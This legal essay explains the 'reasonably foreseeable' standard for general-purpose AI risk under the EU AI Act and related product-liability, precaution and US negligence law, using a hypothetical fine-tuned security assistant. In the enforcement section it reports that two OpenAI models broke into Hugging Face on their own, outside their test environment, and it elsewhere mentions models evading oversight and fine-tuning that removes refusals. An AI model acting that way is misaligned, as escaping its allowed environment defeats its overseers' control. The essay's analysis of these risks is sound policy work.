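# The "reasonably foreseeable" standard for AI model risk, and capability monitoring after fine-tuning

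## The legal standard and the models it covers

"Reasonably foreseeable" is a legal standard that separates the harms a person or firm ought to have anticipated from those nobody could fairly have expected them to anticipate. Courts have long applied versions of it to accidents and defective products. Since August 2025, the AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, has also applied it to developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence models on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in its overview *AI Act*.

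Harm from an AI model is harder to anticipate than harm from a product like a ladder, because the model keeps changing after its developer has assessed it. Other firms train it further, connect it to their own software and use it in ways nobody tested. The Act makes the original developer answerable for some of the consequences, though how many is unsettled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

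### How developers make a model, and how others change it

A general-purpose model is usually a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer sets most of them in one enormous first training run, called pre-training. The network is given text, and often images and code, and predicts the next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Engineers call this self-supervision because nobody has to label the data, as the correct answer is the piece that actually comes next. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but follows instructions unreliably.

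Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand good answers to users' questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use post-training to make a model useful and to build in some of its safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training, so many firms can alter a model they could never have built.

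A finished product's behavior depends on its capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is what the model can do when someone uses it well. A propensity is what it tends to do. An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do, through tools, access or computing power. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a tendency to hallucinate (to produce fluent falsehoods) as an example of a propensity, and access to tools as an example of an affordance. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities that EU guidance tells developers to consider, and lawlessness and unreliability among the propensities. In practice the categories are hard to tell apart. A model that always refuses to write attack code may have the capability without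 the propensity, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot distinguish it from a model that doesn't know how.

### A security firm and its assistant

Suppose a firm that protects other companies' networks fine-tunes a large developer's general-purpose model on years of security-incident logs, which record how intruders got in, what they touched and how the defenders responded. The firm then connects the model to network tools that let it scan machines, read alerts, change firewall rules and shut down accounts, and sells the result as an automated security assistant.

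The fine-tuning probably raises a capability, since knowing how break-ins unfold helps both defenders and attackers. It may also shift a propensity, for instance by making the model more likely to discuss intrusion techniques that it used to refuse to discuss. Adding the network tools changes none of the model's parameters but still makes a large difference, because a model that could only give advice about a firewall can now control one. The original developer neither fine-tuned the model nor added the tools, and may not know that anyone did, which raises the question of what it should have foreseen.

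### Which models the rules reach

*Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The provider is the body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In the example, this is the large developer. The security firm is a downstream modifier, whose duties depend on how much it changed the model; the European Commission accepts that not every fine-tuning creates a new model. The assistant, which combines the model and its tools, is an AI system, and the Act regulates AI systems separately.

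The EU AI Act imposes duties about large-scale harm only for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It uses compute as a threshold because compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble. The total includes compute used for pre-training, generating synthetic data and any fine-tuning before deployment.

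A common rule of thumb makes the threshold more concrete. Training compute comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training lands just above 10^25 FLOP. Now let the security firm fine-tune that model on a billion tokens of incident logs. The same formula gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about one part in 17,000 of the original run. A measure built on compute will barely register the change, whatever the logs do to the model's skill at attacking networks.

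On paper, a provider above the line can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, and the criteria it lists include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. Under the notification rule, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of its becoming known that the model will meet it.

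It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for these models published a statement alongside the guidance in July 2025, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The experts seem right that a fixed number is a poor fit for a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve.

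### Article 3(65), clause by clause

That definition, a single sentence in Article 3(65), first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, the clause excludes any risk that a weaker model would pose equally. Crude phishing emails, which old models write competently, probably fall outside it. Breaking into a well-defended network without help is more likely to qualify, as long as only the leading models can do it.

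Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market" for one of two reasons. The first is the models' reach, which roughly means how widely people use them. The second contains the "reasonably foreseeable" standard and covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, safety, or public health and security.

"Reasonably foreseeable" qualifies the effects, so it refers to what happens to people and institutions. Test scores are only a step towards foreseeing that. The clause also covers "actual" effects, so once harm has occurred, the clause no longer depends on whether anyone could have predicted it (though fault might). Foreseeability therefore matters most between a model's release and the first serious harm, when there is no incident to point to and the provider has only its own judgement of what is likely.

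The sentence ends by requiring something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the line of firms and users between the developer and the final effect. It is unclear whether "that" refers to the risk or the effects, but this rarely makes a difference. The word "can" matters more, because it means that the spread need not have begun.

If the security assistant misclassifies an alert and cuts off one client for an afternoon, the harm falls far short of a systemic risk. If the same assistant protects four thousand networks, including those of hospitals and power companies, one shared fault could hit many of them together, and the definition starts to fit. The risk can also arise less directly, and this may well be the larger worry for the provider, because people with worse intentions can probably start from the same original model and repeat whatever the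 firm did to it.

The Act's preamble suggests that legislators had harms of this broad kind in mind. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* repeats the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" and applies it to major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Under the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. The recital lists autonomy, access to tools and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence the risk, and it names offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A provider would struggle to argue that hacking, as a category, was unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether the provider should have foreseen this particular route, through incident logs and firewall controls, and the answer depends on how specific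 the law expects foresight to be.

### What providers of these models must do

*Article 55*, as reproduced on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's reference site for the Act, gives the provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

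The word "foreseeable" does not appear in those duties, but it is part of the definition of systemic risk, so a provider has to ask which effects are foreseeable to tell which possible risks are systemic. The second duty covers risks from the *use* of a model as well as from its development and release, so a provider also has to consider what others do with the model. The European Commission's text of *Recital 114* calls for the main evaluations to take place before a model first reaches the market, but it also calls for providers to "continuously assess and mitigate" the risks, with monitoring after release.

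Article 55 gives little detail about how to do any of this. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts, provides more. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the risks identified always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence is clearly relevant to the security assistant.

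In the Code, Samwald and colleagues write that assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software into which someone may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. The chapter binds only model providers, but under this passage they should also consider systems that other people will build. In the example, the original provider should therefore consider network tools, to the extent that it could reasonably foresee them.

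Signing the Code is optional, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a harmonised European standard must show the European Commission another adequate means of meeting the duties. The main benefit of signing is predictability, because the Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

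### Enforcement since August 2026

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out. It acts through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing. Article 3 treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. For the first year, the duties applied without penalties. Penalties have applied since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

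*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, using outside experts and access that can include source code. *Article 93* lets it request measures, up to withdrawal or recall of the model. However, it can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying news story might well prompt an evaluation, but it would not be enough to justify requesting those measures.

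The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The negligence test arguably makes foreseeability relevant to fines too, because it is hard to call a provider careless about a danger it had no reason to expect. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that being headquartered outside Europe is no defence, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

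The Commission used the first of these powers almost at once, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks the document's title, "Simple request for information", undersold it. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers, the firms that build systems on other people's models. The security firm could use that channel if it thought the original provider was failing its duties.

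Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the content in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after public release. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

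The requests followed a summer of security incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

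The provider in the example could receive such a request even if nothing had gone wrong at the security firm. Much would then depend on whether the provider, in its risk assessment before release, had considered customers who fine-tune on security data and attach network tools, and if it had not, whether it should have.

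## What makes an effect reasonably foreseeable in EU law

Whether the provider should have considered the security firm depends on the meaning of "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that the AI Act uses repeatedly but never defines on its own. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers. Until the EU's Court of Justice interprets the wording, the best evidence of its meaning is in similar provisions, the older product law it comes from, and judgments about how much proof of a risk public authorities need before they may act on it.

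### Similar wording elsewhere

| Provision | Wording | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) and recital 110 | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Large-scale effects of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Uses of an AI system outside its intended purpose |
| AI Act, Article 9 | "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | Risks of a high-risk AI system in its intended use |
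| AI Act, Article 55 | "possible systemic risks" | Systemic risks from developing, releasing or using a model |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | Effects of very large online platforms and search engines |

Article 3(13) comes nearest to a definition. In the European Commission's text, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". This is circular because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It does establish that the misuse only has to be something that *may* result, and that it can come from interaction with other systems as well as from people.

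The definition suits a finished product better than a model. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The security assistant's purpose is to defend its owner's network, so a client who used it to probe a competitor's network would be misusing it. The general-purpose model underneath has no single purpose to depart from, which may be why the definition of systemic risk refers to effects rather than misuse.

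Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's reference site, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any other risks that emerge from data gathered after release. The legislators listed known risks separately from foreseeable ones, so a risk can evidently be foreseeable even if the provider doesn't know about it. They also seem to have expected that providers would not foresee every risk, and left the rest to monitoring.

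Providers need not follow Article 9 yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Even after 2027, Article 9 may not apply to the security assistant, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" that make infrastructure software high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out more generally in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, count as AI systems under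 the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

Article 55 covers only *systemic* risks, so the foreseeability part of that definition still matters, even though the article's word "possible" is broader on its face. "Possible" probably determines how widely the provider must search, since it has to examine candidate risks before it can know which ones are systemic.

The wording closest to this definition is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and other interests. The AI Act's drafters appear to have borrowed this wording and added "reasonably". The extra word arguably narrows the standard, but probably makes little practical difference, because Article 34 already requires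 platforms to take severity and probability into account. The two laws also overlap when a very large platform contains an AI system. In that case, the Omnibus's preamble makes the platform's existing risk assessment the starting point for assessing the system.

The newest and most detailed use of the phrase concerns the AI Act's ban on systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers systems built to produce such material. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council extend it to systems for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible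 outcome" and which lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

On this wording, a provider must anticipate users who rephrase a blocked request, but probably not users who retrain the system to remove its refusals. Once it observes or hears of circumvention, it must take reasonable corrective measures. The ban concerns finished systems, and recital 110 suggests that the same limit does not apply to systemic risk, because it names the potential to remove guardrails as a factor in that risk. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version may clarify how much modification is "significant".

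### Product safety and product liability

Engineers worked with the concept of foreseeable misuse for decades before AI developers did. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, standing on a chair to change a light bulb is misuse, but every chair maker should design for it. EU machinery law adopted much the same wording as the guide. The AI Act's definition of misuse follows this model and adds interaction with other systems as a possible cause. The Act's definition of risk also closely matches the guide's. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, likewise trace that definition to a technical approach that presupposes risk can be calculated.

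Predictable misuse is still foreseeable when the supplier forbids it, because it is predictable that users will ignore the manual. The same reasoning should apply to a ban on hacking in a model's terms of service, which is, if anything, evidence that the provider thought of hacking.

Product liability law applies after an injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Foreseeability still matters because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts judge this partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the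 circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. For the security assistant, those products would include the firewalls and alert systems it controls.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer in law. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also alters the hazard or increases the risk. The security firm might well count as a manufacturer under this test. The original provider could still be liable as the maker of a defective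 component, though it would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of the firm's product.

The directive also keeps a defence for undiscoverable defects. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew, did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Member states can exclude this defence for some products. The Court of Justice interpreted the older directive the same way in 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95). It applied the standard of the most advanced knowledge, regardless of the industry's usual practice, provided that knowledge was accessible. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local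 journal. Nobody could fairly expect a European manufacturer to know of that work.

For AI, the reference to control may be the most important part. A company that runs its model on its own servers and keeps updating it can remain in control for years, and new research counts against it throughout that time. An experiment showing how to disable a model's refusals would be accessible to every provider on the day it was published.

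The directive compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, so a hospital whose network failed could not use it to recover its own losses. Because it does not enforce the AI Act's standard, it is better evidence of how European courts are likely to approach foreseeability than of what providers owe the Commission. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt more directly with fault, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

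### When a risk is purely hypothetical

Product law helps show which behaviour to anticipate. It is less helpful on how much evidence of a feared harm is required, especially if the harm has never occurred. The most useful EU judgments on the question of evidence are about antibiotics in animal feed.

In 1998 the Council of the EU banned several antibiotics used to make livestock grow faster, including Pfizer's virginiamycin and Alpharma's bacitracin zinc. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans, making related medicines useless. The science was incomplete, and the EU's committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern had started.

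Pfizer and Alpharma both sued and lost. In its September 2002 judgments (*Pfizer*, T-13/99, and *Alpharma*, T-70/99), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that an authority may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical view of the risk, resting on scientifically unverified conjecture. But the authority may act without conclusive proof if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. The Council could depart from its committee's opinion if its reasons were of comparable scientific quality.

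These cases both apply and limit the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before the science is settled. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Alpharma* for the principle's role in EU risk regulation. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) finds precaution in the AI Act's outright bans and proportionality in its graded duties for everything else. In the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues invoke precaution for systemic risks where data are missing or poor, and conclude that providers should extrapolate from current adoption and research trends when they identify risks.

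*Pfizer* and *Alpharma* restrict public authorities and do not directly determine what a company must foresee, but the two questions are fairly closely related. If the Commission cannot lawfully order a provider to guard against a conjectured harm, it would make little sense to call that harm reasonably foreseeable. Equally, a provider can't dismiss a harm as hypothetical just because nobody has yet seen it happen from start to finish.

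It is less clear what would adequately support a claim of danger from a capability that no model has yet shown. Steadily rising scores on realistic hacking tests would probably be enough, but a series of conceivable steps with no evidence for any of them probably would not.

### Four questions about the security assistant

The standard raises four questions: who must be able to foresee the effect, on what information, in how much detail, and how probable the effect must be. The Act does not expressly answer any of them.

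Foreseeability is most naturally judged by what a competent provider of the same class of model would foresee, regardless of what the actual company thought. Article 9 supports this reading by separating known risks from foreseeable ones, as does the liability directive's reliance on objective knowledge. The standard is demanding for the most advanced models, because the Code generally expects providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer with its own security researchers should consider what a model learns from incident logs, even though an ordinary software company might never do so. Fines also require intention or negligence by the actual company.

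That competent provider would have all publicly accessible information, plus whatever it learns from its position in the market. The public information includes recital 110 itself, which in the European Commission's text lists "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" among the dangers of tool use. The private information could include test results, sales records and customer traffic. If the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, the security firm's logs may be on the provider's servers, and it could hardly claim ignorance. If the firm downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, the provider knows much less about this customer, though it still knows that security firms exist and want such models.

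The Code (Samwald and colleagues) is more lenient about test conditions. These conditions must match the ways people already use similar models, but only if the provider knows of those uses and cannot exclude them for its own model. A provider that knows little about the market would therefore have less to test. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring signatories to gather outside information, for instance through market analyses and incident databases.

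The information also changes over time. Since the provider must assess risks throughout the model's life, an effect that nobody could foresee at release becomes foreseeable once a customer's accident or a research paper reveals it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that risk profiles stay relatively stable after release, which fits agents less well. If they are right, a judgement made at release about what is foreseeable will go out of date sooner than the drafters expected.

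The Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) has no authority in EU law, but it illustrates the difficulty of deciding how much detail must be foreseeable. Workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and a boy suffered severe burns. The defence argued that nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords found for the boy, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable and the exact way they came about did not matter.

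The AI Act can be read the same way, since Article 3(65) refers to broad interests such as public security and recital 110 groups dangers by type. On that reading, the original provider had to foresee that specialised training and network tools could help someone disrupt many networks at once, but not the particular firm, logs or firewall in this case. Details matter more when the provider chooses safeguards, because a safeguard has to block a particular route to harm.

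The hardest question is how probable an effect must be to count as reasonably foreseeable. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method of calculating risk, from the original impact assessment for the Act to the Commission's recent guidelines. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. There are signs, though, that the minimum probability is low. The legislators used the word "likely" where they wanted to require likelihood, as in the ban on systems that exploit vulnerable people, which applies if a system causes significant harm or "is reasonably likely to cause" it. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices contain both standards, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). A provider must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a banned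 purpose, and must adopt safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the two phrases mean different things, "foreseeable" is presumably easier to satisfy.

Severity matters as well as probability, because the Act defines risk as a combination of the two. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of €10 billion in damage has an expected cost of €10 million a year, while a 1 in 10 yearly chance of €1 million in damage has an expected cost of €100,000 a year. The Act does not require this calculation, and Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies considering severity first, which would give rare disasters even more weight.

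A probability also means little until someone specifies the event. Suppose that 2,000 firms adapt the same model, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident with its version. The security firm, looking only at itself, would see a negligible danger. If the chances are independent, the yearly probability of at least one incident across all the firms is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%

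The original provider has to assess the risks of the model as a whole, so the 18% figure is more relevant to it. This is one reason an effect can be foreseeable to the provider even when each customer could honestly call it remote.

Given these answers, the provider in the example very probably should have considered customers who train the model on security data and connect it to live networks. The case for foreseeability would be weaker if the harm had come from a use with no precedent or supporting research, even if the harm was easy to explain afterwards.

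### Narrow and broad readings of systemic risk

A foreseeable effect creates duties under Article 55 only if it is part of a *systemic* risk, and lawyers can read the definition of that term narrowly or broadly.

On the narrow reading, providers need only deal with risks that the most advanced capabilities create. Samwald and colleagues, who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, took this view in their statement. They urged the Commission to publish enforcement priorities under which the duties would apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". They drafted the Code accordingly. Signatories start from a wide list of possible harms, from discrimination to environmental damage, but an essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, while reach is only a contributing characteristic. The narrow reading also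 has a practical argument in its favour, because skilled testers are scarce and testing whether a new model can write a convincing phishing email protects hardly anyone if ten older models already can.

On the narrow reading, however, the duty to assess a capability may lapse even though more people can misuse it. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. A hacking skill that only one model has in January may be common by December, and so no longer specific to the frontier.

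Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that wide use can create systemic risk without any frontier capability. Their study was written for the Commission's research centre but does not represent the Commission's position. Their main example is bias. A chat assistant with a slight political slant barely affects any one user, but it could shift public debate if millions of people rely on it. They accept that such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but consider them "almost certainly materialising right now". If so, foreseeability hardly matters for these harms, because the definition of systemic risk also covers actual effects.

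The broad reading has support in the text. Article 3(65) mentions impact on the market due to reach separately from reasonably foreseeable effects. An annex to the Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission considers market impact when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. If it designated a popular model that was less capable than the leading ones, then on a strictly narrow reading the provider would have to assess systemic risks even though the model had none. EU courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

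Still, the opening words of the definition, "specific to the high-impact capabilities", support the narrow reading. The best compromise may be to use reach to decide which models deserve attention and to estimate how far a harm could spread, but to use capability to decide whether a risk is systemic. Until a court confirms this approach, providers rely on it at their own risk.

On the narrow reading, the security assistant's risk probably falls outside Article 55 if an older model would be just as dangerous after training on the same logs. On a broad reading, the assistant's four thousand client networks might be enough to bring the risk under Article 55. Röttger and colleagues would not necessarily go that far, because they measure reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model, and their study excludes use in critical settings.

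### Providers who do not look

A vague standard tempts providers to avoid testing, because a provider that never tests its model for hacking skill can later claim to be surprised by it. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Gasiola and colleagues fear a related practice they call "risk hacking", in which companies that may choose how to measure risk pick a method that gives a low result.

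The usual reply is that the test is objective, so a provider that should have foreseen an effect is not excused because it failed to. The reply is stronger for the most advanced models, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate them, and a provider that doesn't is in breach whether or not any harm follows. The AI Office can also run its own evaluation and compare the results with what the provider reported.

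An objective test works well against one provider that ignores a danger its competitors investigate. It works less well if none of them investigates the danger, because a court then has no better-informed competitor to use as the standard. The test depends on knowledge that somebody has produced and others can obtain, and only a few companies can study the most advanced models from the inside. Outside researchers with real access to the models would help, since their published findings would raise the standard for every provider.

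The rules on modification also give manufacturers an incentive to leave foreseeable changes out of their risk assessments, and an objective standard of foreseeability does not remove it. Under the Product Liability Directive's general test, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. Article 3(23) of the AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that writes in its assessment that customers will retrain its model on security data may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to those customers than one that omits this. A court could remove the incentive by treating a change as foreseen whenever a competent assessor would have foreseen it, but neither text requires this.

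There is some evidence that companies also have an incentive to document risks. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, attorneys and insurers, which indicated that thorough records of how a company governs its risks can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. AI providers may not receive the same credit if they document a danger and then release the model anyway. Much will depend on how the AI Office treats the first providers that do this.

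## Foreseeability in United States statutes and lawsuits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. A few states have passed laws on advanced AI models, and the judge-made law of negligence and product liability applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else. Foreseeability mostly determines which risks a developer has to assess and document under the state laws, and it can determine whether the developer pays for an injury in a negligence suit.

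### Negligence and defective products

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. Foreseeability helps determine whom the defendant owed a duty and which of the resulting harms the defendant is liable for.

The classic case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked loose his parcel, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far down the platform. New York's highest court ruled against her four to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards owed her no duty of care because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing there. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability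 matters later, when a court decides which consequences of an act the defendant is liable for.

American courts now use foreseeability in both ways, though states differ on the details. Suppose the security assistant wrongly locks a hospital's accounts. Patients are an obvious group to whom its makers might owe a duty of care, and a delayed operation is the kind of harm that makes the tool dangerous. If a visitor trips over a technician's cable during the repairs, the lockout is still a cause of the fall, but a court would probably find the injury too remote from the original carelessness.

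Foreseeability is often not enough to make a defendant liable for negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses had lost income because of a huge gas leak. The loss was easy to foresee, but California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover it because they had suffered no injury or property damage. By the same reasoning, shops that lost a day's trade because of the assistant's error might recover nothing from its makers in negligence.

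Foreseeability also matters in product liability, which concerns the condition of the product more than the conduct of its maker. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Reasonably foreseeable use includes predictable misuse, as it does in the EU directive.

States differ on whether a manufacturer is liable when someone else has altered its product. In California, a later modification generally excuses the manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. New York law is more favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for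 the design, despite evidence that the manufacturer could have anticipated the change. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals seems similar to cutting a hole in a safety gate, so the same injury could lead to different results in the two states.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

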